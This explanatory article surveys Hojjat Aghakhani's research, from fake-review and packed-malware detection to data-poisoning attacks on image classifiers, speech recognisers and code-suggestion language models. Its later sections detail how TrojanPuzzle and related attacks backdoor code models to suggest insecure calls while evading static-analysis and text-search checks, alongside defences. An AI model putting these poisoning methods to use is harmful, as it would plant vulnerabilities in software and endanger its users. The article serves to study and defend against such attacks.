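# Hojjat Aghakhani's research on data poisoning: code-suggestion models, image classifiers and speech recognition

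## Aghakhani's career, his early work on detection, and what data poisoning is

Hojjat Aghakhani is a computer-security researcher who studies what happens to machine-learning systems when someone tampers with their training data. His best-known work is TrojanPuzzle, an attack on code-suggestion models, which are language models that propose the next lines of code as a programmer types. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can get such a model to suggest an insecure line of code without placing the whole line in the training data. Developers train these models on huge amounts of public code that hardly anyone has vetted. An obvious safeguard is to search that code for known insecure lines and discard the files that contain them. TrojanPuzzle matters because such a search would not find the whole line in the attacker's files.

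Aghakhani earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Sharif University of Technology in Iran (2011–2016) and a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Santa Barbara (2016–2023). His doctoral advisers, Christopher Kruegel and Giovanni Vigna, co-authored every paper from 2018 onwards that is listed on his dblp bibliography page, *Hojjat Aghakhani*. His first publication was a 2016 simulation study of an early form of breast cancer. He did part of the TrojanPuzzle work as a research intern at Microsoft Research, and six of that paper's ten authors were Microsoft employees. The conference version came out in 2024. *DEEPCAPA*, by Vasan, Aghakhani and colleagues, came out the same year and presents a system that identifies the capabilities of malware that a detector has already caught.

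Aghakhani's dissertation, *Machine Learning and Security in Adversarial Settings* (2023), splits his doctoral work into two periods. In his first years, he used machine learning to detect fake reviews and malware. He then attacked machine learning itself, with Bullseye Polytope (against image classifiers), VenoMave (against speech recognition) and finally TrojanPuzzle. The detection work is less well known, but one of its results explains much about why poisoning works.

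### Fake reviews

Training a classifier to spot fake reviews requires examples of real and fake ones, but almost nobody knows for certain which reviews on a website are fake. In *Detecting Deceptive Reviews using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Aghakhani, Machiry and colleagues (2018) tried to overcome this shortage with FakeGAN, a system that writes additional fake reviews for training. It builds on the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which a generator produces artificial examples, a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. FakeGAN has one generator and two discriminators. The main discriminator, D, separates truthful reviews from deceptive ones and counts the generator's output as deceptive. The helper, D′, separates deceptive reviews written by people from those written by the generator. The generator's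 reward is the sum of the two scores, so it does best with a review that D classifies as truthful and D′ classifies as a human-written fake. The researchers' aim was to train D, which they kept as their detector, whereas most projects of this type aim to produce a good generator.

They tested it on 800 positive reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half came from established TripAdvisor users, and half were invented by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Fixing the length at 200 words left 685 reviews. D reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with about 89.8% for an earlier supervised method (one that learns only from labelled examples). Without the second discriminator, accuracy was lower, at 84% for the best version and about 65% for the worst. Training was sensitive to the choice of settings, and with one poor choice accuracy fluctuated around 77%.

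A gap of 0.7 percentage points on 685 reviews is about five reviews, far too few to rank the two methods. FakeGAN also used the labels of all its training reviews, so the experiment does not show that it can work with fewer. Mechanical Turk workers wrote all the fakes and a different group wrote all the truthful reviews, so a classifier could score well by recognizing the workers' writing habits.

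Aghakhani later helped Shirin Nilizadeh with OneReview (2019), which went beyond the text of reviews by comparing a business's reputation across Yelp and TripAdvisor and looking for suspicious changes. In *Fraud Review Detection*, a 2021 survey of the field, Shehnepoor, Togneri and colleagues still listed the shortage of labels among the long-standing problems and added a newer one, reviews written by bots. Some of the larger datasets in their survey have labels only from another automated system. For example, the "ground truth" for a collection of 608,598 Yelp reviews is the output of Yelp's own recommender system, so a detector trained on it learns to reproduce Yelp's judgments, including any mistakes.

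### Malware and the packing problem

*Static analysis* examines a suspicious program's headers, printable text and raw bytes without running it. *Dynamic analysis* runs the program in an isolated environment and records what it does. Dynamic analysis gives a clearer picture of behaviour, but it takes a lot of computing power, and some malware checks for such an environment and does nothing malicious while inside one. Aghakhani also worked on dynamic analysis, as a co-author of Neurlux, a 2019 system that classifies programs from dynamic-analysis reports. By the late 2010s, several security companies were selling products that used machine learning to judge programs on static features alone.

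Packing is an obstacle for such products. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores the original code when the program starts, so a static tool has mostly scrambled bytes to analyze. Malware authors pack programs to hide them, while ordinary software companies do it to protect intellectual property and prevent licence abuse. In one security vendor's data, about 75% of malicious files and up to 50% of benign ones were packed. Static classifiers still had good published results on packed files, but many experts suspected that they were simply detecting packing, which is more common in malware.

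In 2020 Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues tested that suspicion in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*. They collected 50,724 Windows programs found "in the wild" and determined which were malicious and which were packed. They ran these through nine available packers and one they wrote themselves, which gave them another 341,444 programs whose packer they knew for certain. From each program they extracted 56,543 static features, such as header fields, the names of imported functions and short byte sequences. The results they report come from a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

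They first trained the classifier on a deliberately naive dataset, in which all the benign programs were unpacked and all the malicious ones were packed. When tested on benign programs that were not in the training set, it wrongly flagged 2.64% of the unpacked ones and 23.40% of the packed ones.

In a harsher test, the researchers packed the benign training programs with four of the packers, which they called "good", and the malicious ones with the remaining five, the "bad" packers. For testing, they swapped the two groups, so benign programs were packed with bad packers and malicious programs with good ones. They repeated this for every way of splitting the nine, and accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%. Guessing would have got about half right. The classifier did so much worse because it had learned to label programs by their packer, which predicted the label in training and was easy to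 recognise (another classifier identified it with 99.99% precision and recall).

Aghakhani and colleagues were surprised by how well the classifier did when benign and malicious programs used the same packers in the same proportions. Even with no unpacked programs in the training set, it wrongly flagged only 12.24% of benign programs and missed 11.16% of malicious ones. So packers do leave usable information behind, though much of it was peculiar. Among the most useful features were traces of .CAB headers, the opening bytes of a type of compressed archive that some programs carry among their resources. Most packers leave these headers alone, and in the packed collection they occurred in 28,765 benign programs and only 2,428 malicious ones. A .CAB header has no bearing on whether a program does harm, but it happened to be a good predictor in this collection.

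Predictors like that tend to fail when the collection changes. The researchers left one packer at a time out of the training data and then tested the classifier on programs from that packer. With six of the nine, the false-positive rate (the share of benign programs that the classifier flags as malicious) stayed between about 5% and 17%. With the other three it was much worse:

| Packer left out of training | Benign programs wrongly flagged | Malicious programs missed |
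|---|---|---|
| tElock | 43.65% | 2.02% |
| PECompact | 47.49% | 2.14% |
| kkrunchy | 83.06% | 2.50% |

The paper traces these failures to particular missing clues. Few of the programs that tElock and PECompact managed to pack had .CAB headers, and kkrunchy strips out version information that the other packers usually keep and that the classifier relied on. A classifier trained on all nine packers was then tested on packed programs from the wild, many of them presumably made with packers absent from its training data. This time it made the opposite error, missing about 42% of the malware (41.98% in the paper's introduction, 41.84% in its detailed results). That is a serious figure because malware authors often prefer custom packers to publicly available ones.

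The researchers' own packer encrypts the entire original program, so a static classifier should have had no useful information. Its accuracy was still 72.67%, because it was using file size and entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look, and benign programs in the collection were larger on average. When the researchers removed those two features and selected again from the rest using balanced data, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance.

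Commercial products did no better. In February 2019 the team submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious programs from each packer to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, and looked at six engines whose makers describe them as machine learning on static features. Depending on the engine and packer, these flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign programs, and nearly the same share of the malicious ones. Of the programs packed with PELock, for example, one engine flagged 81.48% of the benign ones and 81.68% of the malicious ones, so its verdict was almost useless for telling them apart. Since all six engines had this problem, one badly built product is unlikely to explain it. The researchers also packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 with Themida, a commercial packer, and more than ten antivirus tools flagged 564 of them. VirusTotal discourages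 using its service to compare products, and the paper does not rank the engines.

Researchers who need labelled malware often take their labels from VirusTotal. If its engines label packed benign programs as malicious, those errors enter the next training set, and the next classifier learns them. Aghakhani and colleagues describe an endless loop in which new detectors rely on polluted datasets and then pollute future ones.

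Later work qualifies the 2020 findings without overturning them. In 2023 Dambra, Han and colleagues, in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, collected 67,000 malicious programs from 670 families and checked whether a static classifier did worse on families that use more packing. They found no significant correlation (0.015 for telling malware from benign software, 0.0001 for naming the family). They explain this partly by the 2020 finding that common packers leave areas of the file untouched, and they warn that custom packers may well differ. However, the correlation covers only malware families. A classifier that treats packing itself as a bad sign would still do well on packed malware, so the result doesn't show how well classifiers handle packed benign software, which was the main worry in 2020. Their static classifier also did worse on new material,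 with accuracy falling from about 96% in ordinary tests to 81.5% on programs from families absent from its training data.

In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) used the 2020 collection to study which features drive a neural network's classifications. They trained the network on six mixtures, ranging from one with no packed benign programs to one where every benign program was packed. Each time, they approximated the network with a small decision tree and inspected the tree's most important features by hand. About 85–90% of these features were packing traces, file-format metadata or fragments of text, all unrelated to malicious behaviour. Deciding what counts as "behaviour" took human judgement, and most of the experiments reuse the 2020 programs, so the study is more a closer look at the earlier finding than an independent confirmation of it.

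Detecting that a program is packed seems to be easier than detecting that it is malicious. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) reports that packing detectors trained on a varied set of known packers also work on unfamiliar ones. Identifying the specific packer is harder. According to *PackHero* (2025), earlier methods need substantial rework whenever a new packer or a variant of an old one appears.

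### From accidental patterns to planted ones

The malware study supports the view that a machine-learning model learns any regularity in its training data that helps it predict the labels, whether or not its makers intended it to. Packers, .CAB headers and file sizes served as stand-ins for malice because they correlated with it in the data. Those correlations were accidental, except in the good-and-bad-packer test, where the researchers created one deliberately. An attacker who can add examples to the training data can also create such correlations deliberately.

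Aghakhani explains that he turned to poisoning because neural networks need a great deal of data, which developers often take from the Internet, and careful vetting is "expensive, if not impossible". Networks cope well with the natural noise in such data, he writes, but less well with noise that an adversary has designed. He is even more worried about federated learning, which keeps the training data on users' own devices for privacy, because the developer cannot check the data at all. He also cites a survey of 28 organisations that identified poisoning as the most severe threat to machine-learning systems, though the survey is evidence of what practitioners fear and provides little evidence of how often anyone has carried out such an attack.

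The terms *data poisoning* and *targeted poisoning* recur in all of his later work. Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by planting crafted examples in its training data. An attacker might, for instance, upload doctored files to a public code repository from which a developer later collects training material. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything. Targeted poisoning changes the output only for inputs the attacker has chosen, so a speech recogniser might get one particular recording wrong and transcribe the rest as well as before. A developer who checks only the average accuracy will probably not notice the attack.

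A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until the input contains a certain feature, the *trigger*. Aghakhani and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which a code-completion model recommended an insecure encryption mode when triggered by the programmer's use of common encryption functions. Some targeted attacks need no trigger. For example, the attacker may want one specific photograph misclassified, with no special mark on it.

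*Clean-label poisoning* is poisoning in which every planted example carries the label a human would give it. For example, an attacker might plant a photograph of a dog, correctly labelled "dog", with changes to the pixels too slight to notice. A person checking the labels could catch a dog labelled "cat", but this photograph would pass because its label is right.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller or more specific dataset. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general language model on Python code. Fine-tuning is common because training a large model from scratch is so expensive. It also gives attackers a second opportunity, since they can poison the fine-tuning dataset even if the original training data was clean.

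Poisoning differs from an attack that uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered at run time, after training has finished. In the malware study, Aghakhani and colleagues made such examples from 2,494 malicious programs that their classifier had caught, adding bytes typical of benign software without affecting what the programs do. The classifier then let 2,483 of them through. This attack leaves the model unchanged, so the attacker has to alter every program. A poisoner instead changes the model through its training data, and needs some way to influence that data before or during training. The input can then stay exactly as the victim produced it, such as an ordinary spoken sentence or half-finished function, so a defender may notice nothing odd about it. The evidence is in the training set, which, as Aghakhani points out, developers usually do not release with the model.

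## Poisoning image and speech models with correctly labelled examples

The first of Aghakhani's attacks on machine learning, Bullseye Polytope, targets image classifiers and relies on simple geometry. A neural network turns an image into a long list of numbers, its *features*, and the network's last layer uses them to choose a label. These numbers are the image's coordinates in a *feature space*, where images that the network processes similarly lie close together. The last layer is a linear classifier, so it separates the labels with flat boundaries, for example with ships on one side and frogs on the other.

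Many developers take a feature extractor (all the layers before the last) that someone else has trained and fine-tune it on a few hundred images of their own. They can freeze the extractor and train only the last layer, or retrain the whole network. In this research, the attacker gets a few altered but correctly labelled images into the fine-tuning set.

### From Feature Collision to Bullseye Polytope

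*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced Feature Collision, the earliest attack of this kind. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of a frog as a ship. The attacker takes a picture of a ship and adjusts its pixels slightly, so that it still looks like a ship but its features nearly match the frog's. During training, the classifier's boundary shifts to group this picture with the other ships. The frog photograph is very close to it in feature space, so the classifier will probably label the frog as a ship too.

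Feature Collision works best when the attacker has the developer's own feature extractor, because a different extractor may place the two images far apart. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that forcing such a close match also tends to leave visible traces of the target. In one of their examples, parts of a fish showed up in pictures of hooks.

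Their own attack, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with several poisons (the altered images) so that it lies inside their *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. On a flat surface, a convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. If all the pins are on one side of a straight line, so is everything inside the band. Likewise, a linear classifier that labels every poison "ship" must also label anything inside their convex hull "ship", including the frog.

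A point is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the poisons, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The attacker does not know the developer's extractor, so Convex Polytope uses *m* substitute networks and looks for *k* poisons, and weights for them, that make this loss as small as possible:

$$L_{CP}=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i}\frac{\lVert t_i-a_i\rVert^2}{\lVert t_i\rVert^2},\qquad a_i=\sum_{j}c_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

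Here t_i is the target's position in the feature space of substitute network *i*, p_ij is the position of poison *j* in the same space, and a_i is the average of the poisons' positions, weighted by c_ij. The loss measures how far the target is from the closest weighted average the attacker has found. A separate limit, ε, caps the change to any pixel.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Bullseye Polytope* that this loss reaches zero as soon as the target is anywhere in the hull, even just inside the edge. For example, in a two-dimensional feature space, poisons at (1,1), (5,1) and (1,5) surround a target at (1.1,1.1). Weights of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025 reproduce the target exactly, so the loss is zero and the attacker has no reason to adjust the poisons further. But the target is only 0.1 from the nearest edge. If the developer's extractor places it at (0.9,1.1) and leaves the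 poisons where they are, the target is outside the hull and the guarantee no longer applies.

Bullseye Polytope fixes every weight at 1/*k*:

$$L_{BP}=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i}\frac{\lVert t_i-b_i\rVert^2}{\lVert t_i\rVert^2},\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}p_{ij}$$

The attacker can now lower the loss only by moving the poisons' unweighted average, b_i, towards the target. In the example, that average is (7/3, 7/3) and the loss is about 0.63. The loss falls to zero only when the average reaches the target at (1.1, 1.1). If the attacker could move the whole triangle there without changing its shape, the target would be 0.94 from the nearest edge instead of 0.1, which leaves far more room for differences between extractors.

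Keeping the weights fixed also makes the attack faster. Convex Polytope recalculates the best weights for every substitute network each time the poisons change. It took about 17 hours to make five poisons on a graphics processor, and about 15 of those hours were spent calculating weights.

Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other fixed sets of weights to check whether the improvement came simply from fixing the weights, whatever their values. More even weights generally did better, especially against unfamiliar types of network, which supports the idea that the improvement comes from centring the target.

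### Results on image classifiers

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. The developer fine-tunes on 500 images, 50 from each class, and five of the ship images are poisons. An attack succeeds if the fine-tuned classifier labels one chosen frog image as a ship. The researchers repeated this with 50 different frog images and eight victim networks. For the frozen-extractor tests, they made the poisons with 18 substitute networks, and two of the eight victims had designs that none of the substitutes shared.

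With a frozen extractor, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was on average 7.44 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's. This average covers the whole optimisation run, so it partly reflects how much sooner Bullseye Polytope becomes effective. When the developer retrained the whole network, the gain was 26.75 points after 1,500 rounds. Both figures are for a variant that computes the poisons' features three times per round, with random parts of the substitute networks switched off, and averages the results. Without this averaging, the gain on retrained networks was 18.25 points.

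Bullseye Polytope's advantage in speed was larger than its advantage in success rate. With ten poisons and 800 rounds, it took 7 minutes and succeeded 57.75% of the time, while Convex Polytope took 603 minutes and succeeded 51.25% of the time. With five poisons, the success rates were 42.5% and 37.25%. The attacks usually failed because the fine-tuning set contained genuine frogs very close to the target. The three-draw variant succeeded 40.83% of the time across all 90 pairs of classes, compared with 47.25% for frogs and ships. Accuracy on other images hardly changed.

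All of this assumes that the attacker has the exact photograph the classifier will later receive, which is unlikely for a real object. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues mirrored the target image in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), and Feature Collision then succeeded only 7% of the time.

Aghakhani and colleagues therefore made a version that averages the features of several photographs of the same object and centres the poisons on that average. They tested it on photographs of 14 cars, taken from all sides as each car rotated, and tried to make the classifier label a car as a frog. With five photographs of a car and a frozen extractor, the attack succeeded on 49.56% of unseen views of the same car, over 16 percentage points more than with one photograph, and still needed only five poisons. It failed on about half of the new views, so an attacker who needs to fool the classifier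 every time could not rely on it.

### How much the attacker needs to know

In the main experiments, the attacker trained the substitute networks on the same images used to train the developer's extractor. When half the images overlapped, Bullseye Polytope kept an advantage of roughly 6 to 9 points. With no overlap, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, and Bullseye Polytope was hardly better than the other. Aghakhani and colleagues argue that this condition is harsher than researchers usually assume. It is also plausible, since companies often keep their training data private.

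Schwarzschild and colleagues included Bullseye Polytope in an independent benchmark that put several attacks through the same tests, with 100 trials for each result below. They gave the attacker one network and allowed pixel changes less than a third as large as in the main Bullseye experiments. These are the success rates against frozen extractors:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unknown networks | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, unknown networks |
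|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 3% | 0.5% |

In the benchmark, Bullseye Polytope did far better than the other attacks when the attacker knew the network. Against unknown networks on CIFAR-10, it did about as well as the rest and slightly worse than a backdoor attack. Aghakhani and colleagues then tested the benchmark's poisons on more networks and got success rates of 6–10%. The 10% was for a network with the same architecture as the attacker's but different learned weights, so knowing the architecture alone helped little. The benchmark's poisons were made with one substitute network instead of 18, which probably explains part of the drop from the team's own results.

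Bullseye Polytope and its two predecessors were not designed for networks trained from scratch, where the feature space keeps changing. In that setting, Bullseye Polytope had a success rate of 2.33% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Witches' Brew, an attack designed for training from scratch, reached 32% on TinyImageNet.

Averages like these also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained networks on clean data and recorded how consistently they classified each test image. In tests with a known, frozen extractor, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 94.7% of the images that were hardest for the networks to classify and on 49.8% of the easiest. An attacker with a specific target may therefore have a much lower chance of success than the published average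 suggests, and a defender can find the most vulnerable images without running any attack.

There is also some doubt about how "clean" the poisons are. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that several supposedly clean-label attacks left obvious distortions. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that their own attack adds noticeable noise at the usual setting of ε = 0.1. At 0.03 the distortions were much fainter, but the success rate fell from 42.5% to 33%.

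### Defences against the image attacks

A defender can look for the mismatch between a poison's label, "ship", and its position among frogs in feature space. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing each training image with its *k* nearest neighbours and discarding it if its label is not the most common one among them. They recommend making *k* more than twice the number of poisons, so that real frogs outnumber poisons among the neighbours. Defenders don't know how many poisons there are, but they can choose a large *k*. In the paper's tests, the method caught 799 of 800 Feature Collision poisons and discarded 0.6% of the clean images. Against Convex Polytope, it caught nearly all the poisons and discarded 4.3% of the clean images.

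Bullseye Polytope resists the defence better than Convex Polytope when *k* is small. With five poisons and *k* = 1, its success rate fell from 42.5% to 20.5%, while Convex Polytope's fell to 6.75%. At *k* = 10, Bullseye Polytope never succeeded. The defence discarded about 26 of the 500 images, including almost all five poisons and about 21 clean images. With ten poisons and *k* = 22, the attack's success rate fell to 0.25% and the defence discarded about 31 images. Aghakhani and colleagues criticise the defence because most of the images it discards are harmless, but losing about 4% of a dataset seems a modest loss if it stops the attack.

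The defence depends on having enough genuine examples of the target's class. It can fail if the poisons outnumber them, or if the target belongs to none of the classes. The researchers tested the second case with photographs of flowers that they wanted a CIFAR-10 classifier to label as ships. With 25 poisons and *k* = 50, the attack still worked 66% of the time. The defence stopped it only with *k* above 150, which also removed about 45 clean images.

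More recent tests gave similar results. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found that Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95–100% of CIFAR-10 trials when the attacker knew the extractor and the developer had no defence. Deep k-NN reduced this to 0–20%. Their own method reduced it to zero by comparing each training image with 20 images that an expert had confirmed as clean and two confirmed as poisoned. It removed at most 2% of the training set, though roughly a third to a half of the removed images were clean. Finding the two poisoned images may be the hard part, since in a study Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this general type.

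### VenoMave and speech recognition

*VENOMAVE* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020; final version 2023) applied the same idea to speech recognition. It attacked recognisers that cut a recording into short, overlapping frames. A neural network assigns each frame to a fragment of a word, and a second component finds the most probable words from the sequence of fragments. To have a spoken "eight" transcribed as "nine", the attacker therefore has to change the network's output for a series of frames.

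VenoMave treats each frame as a separate poisoning attack. It first picks a typical sequence of fragments for "nine", based on how often each one occurs in the training data. For each frame of the target recording, it then selects training frames that actually contain the wanted fragment and alters them so that their average features match the target frame's. This is the Bullseye loss with equal weights. If the original fragment is common in the training data, VenoMave uses more poison frames to offset the larger number of genuine examples.

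Developers generally train speech recognisers from scratch, so the attacker cannot count on a fixed feature space. VenoMave therefore starts each round by training a new set of substitute networks on the poisoned data, then adjusts the poisons to suit them. The success rate was 43.33% with one substitute network and 86.67% with eight.

The 86.67% is 26 out of 30 recordings of single digits. On average, the attacker altered 25.44 seconds of audio, or 0.17% of the training set. The altered audio was spread over about 388 of the 8,623 training recordings, so the attacker would need to tamper with about 4.5% of the files. Accuracy on ordinary test recordings dropped by about one percentage point, to 97.84%.

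The attack still succeeded 86.67% of the time when the attacker knew much less, with the developer using a different network and training it on recordings of entirely different speakers. Bullseye Polytope did far worse in the comparable image test, but these speech networks were very small, with two or three hidden layers and between about 55,000 and 100,000 adjustable values, and they had to recognise only eleven words. The results therefore give little indication of how well the attack would work on the large recognisers in today's phones and voice assistants.

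The researchers simulated three rooms with different amounts of echo to test whether the target recording would still work when played aloud. The success rate ranged from 33.33% to 73.33%. They also tried Speech Commands, a dataset with 35 words, and report an 80% success rate on 15 recordings. That would be 12 successes, but their list of individual results shows only 11.

Twenty-three English speakers transcribed poisoned recordings from 12 successful attacks, and their transcriptions matched the original labels for 87.08% of the recordings. When the researchers used a model of human hearing to make the added noise harder to hear, the attack's success rate fell to 43.33%, and to zero under a stricter limit. The quieter noise did not make the words easier to recognise, as 85% of transcriptions matched the original labels. Aghakhani and colleagues accept that some of their poisons are not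 truly clean-label.

### Clean-label attacks on newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 has applied the clean-label idea to models that handle text, mostly with backdoors. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, explain why correct labels make an attack harder. If an attacker adds a trigger to a hateful tweet and labels it "not hateful", the trigger is the only thing in the text that fits the label. If the tweet was already harmless, its ordinary words fit the label too, so learning the trigger improves the model's predictions less. *HalluProbe* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, likewise describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than mislabelled ones, though harder to detect.

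What counts as clean is also less obvious for text. Researchers often replace words with synonyms and assume that the label still fits. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring cleanness on a scale, based on whether a person would give the altered text the same label, much as the VenoMave listeners did for speech.

Poisoned fine-tuning data can affect large commercial models. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on poisoned versions of a public dataset of instructions and answers. Mixing in clean data could weaken the attack, but only if the defender had enough trusted data.

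## TrojanPuzzle: teaching a code model a line it is never shown whole

A clean-label attack keeps the labels on images and recordings correct, but code-suggestion models learn without labels. They learn to predict what comes next in a file, so every line of training code is an example of what to write after the lines above it. An attacker who wants a model to suggest a particular piece of code, called the *payload*, can publish files in which the payload follows ordinary code.

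Aghakhani and colleagues assume that a developer takes a pretrained language model and fine-tunes it on a large collection of code from public repositories. The attacker controls some of those files and does not need to know the model's architecture. The attack succeeds when a programmer accepts the payload without checking it closely and releases software that contains it. To support the assumption that programmers will do this, the researchers cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people with access to a code-suggestion model produced more security vulnerabilities than people without one. The researchers tested only insecure code as payloads, but they point out that a cloud company could also poison a model to recommend its own libraries over a competitor's.

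### One web page, three attacks

The researchers explain the attacks with a web application written in Flask, a Python framework. One of its functions answers a visitor's request by filling in a page template, for example with the visitor's name. This is the *trigger context*, the kind of situation in which the poisoned model should suggest the payload. A clean model would typically suggest Flask's `render_template` function, which neutralises any HTML in the values it inserts. The attacker wants the model to suggest `jinja2.Template().render()`, which also fills in the template but leaves this protection off, so someone could submit a malicious script instead of a name and have it run in other people's browsers.

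SIMPLE is the researchers' name for an attack that Schuster, Song and colleagues introduced in *You Autocomplete Me* (2020). The attacker collects public files that call `render_template`, replaces the safe call with the unsafe one and publishes the altered files. After training on enough of them, the model associates this type of function with the unsafe call. Schuster and colleagues tested the attack on two autocompletion systems. Their payloads were single attribute names, such as the insecure encryption mode mentioned earlier. The payloads in the TrojanPuzzle paper are several *tokens* long (the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes).

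SIMPLE leaves the unsafe call visible in its poison files. Aghakhani and colleagues checked these files with an existing public rule for Semgrep, a static-analysis tool, and it detected the call in every one.

COVERT, the first of their own attacks, moves the poisoned code into a *docstring*, explanatory text inside a Python file that is not executed. Static-analysis tools usually ignore docstrings, but the model still trains on them. The attacker has to move the whole file into the docstring, because a model trained on docstrings containing only the payload would learn to suggest it only when writing docstrings. A plain text search of the entire file would still find the unsafe call.

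TrojanPuzzle also removes part of the payload, in this case the word `render`. The attacker makes several copies of each COVERT file and, in each copy, replaces `render` with a different random word, first in the line that imports `render_template` from Flask and again in the unsafe call. In the researchers' illustration, one copy has "Home" in both places, another has "All" and a third has "family".

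Language models learn this kind of pattern well because their attention layers let them use earlier text when choosing the next token. When a programmer's file contains the normal import line, the poisoned model can copy `render` from it and produce the complete unsafe call.

### What the poison files leave out

TrojanPuzzle leaves only the chosen tokens out of the poison files, so anyone inspecting those files can find the rest of the payload, including `jinja2.Template()`. The missing tokens must occur in the victim's own code, because the model gets them from there.

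TrojanPuzzle keeps the complete payload out of the attacker's own files, but not necessarily out of the model's other training data. Aghakhani and colleagues collected 614,901 Python files from 18,310 public repositories and found the complete rendering payload seven times. They drew the clean part of the fine-tuning data at random from the same collection, so a model may have seen the whole payload there or in its original training.

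The researchers tested four weaknesses, all of them in the top 12 of a 2022 ranking by MITRE, an organisation that maintains a standard catalogue of software flaws. For each one, they counted how many files with the trigger context also contained the text that TrojanPuzzle needs to copy:

| Weakness | Safe code → payload | Hidden text | Relevant files containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting: a malicious script runs in a visitor's browser | `render_template` → `jinja2.Template().render()` | `render` | 1,319 of 1,345 (98.07%) |
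| Path traversal: a crafted file name gives access to files outside the intended folder | `send_from_directory` → `send_file` | `send` | 77 of 88 (87.5%) |
| Deserialization of untrusted data: loading a malicious data file can let an attacker take unauthorised actions | `yaml.safe_load` → `yaml.load` with the default loader | `aml` | 792 of 862 (91.88%) |
| SQL injection: a user's input alters a database command | `%s` → `'%s'` | the two quotation marks | 93 of 249 (37.35%) |

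TrojanPuzzle uses `aml` because the model's tokenizer splits `yaml` into `y` and `aml`. The first three percentages are high because the payload shares a word with an import line that most such files need anyway. The SQL injection payload has no such shared word, and about 63% of the relevant files lacked the text the attack depends on.

An attacker therefore can't use TrojanPuzzle for every payload. Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy raised this concern and asked for an example involving improper input validation, another common weakness. Aghakhani and colleagues agreed that the attack is not universal, but gave a different reason for not supplying the example: they had found no real code with a suitable context and did not want to test on invented code.

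*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes the same dependence in two newer models, QwenCoder and StarCoder. A scanner that tries to reconstruct an attacker's payload got it wrong for both TrojanPuzzle versions of one vulnerability, because the payload includes a word that the model copies from the trigger.

### How often the attacks worked

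The experiments used two versions of CodeGen, a family of language models from Salesforce, with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). For each attack and weakness, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160, or 0.2%, were poison. They made the poison files by copying each of ten original files 16 times. For SIMPLE and COVERT, the 16 copies were identical to keep the comparison fair, though a real attacker might do better with more originals and fewer duplicates.

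For each weakness, the researchers set aside 40 relevant files and cut each off just before the safe call. They used what remained as a prompt and had the model generate 50 suggestions at each of three *temperatures*, settings that control how random the output is. Their measure, attack@k, is the share of prompts for which at least one of *k* suggestions contains the payload. They report the best result from the three temperatures.

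These are the attack@10 rates, averaged over the four weaknesses and over tests after one, two and three epochs (an epoch is one pass through the fine-tuning data):

| Model and fine-tuning set | SIMPLE | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.00% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files | 35.42% | 34.58% | 18.54% |

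COVERT did almost exactly as well as SIMPLE, so moving the poison into docstrings barely weakened the attack. Hiding part of the payload roughly halved the success rate. With 50 suggestions per prompt, the smaller model's rates rose to 56.88%, 54.58% and 38.54%.

Some of these successes would have happened without poison. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model already produced the path-traversal weakness for 12.5% of prompts at *k* = 10 and the SQL-injection weakness for 2.5%, but never the other two. The average across all four is 3.75%, so TrojanPuzzle added about 17 percentage points and SIMPLE about 38. These are rough estimates, since fine-tuning on clean code might also have changed how often the model produced these weaknesses.

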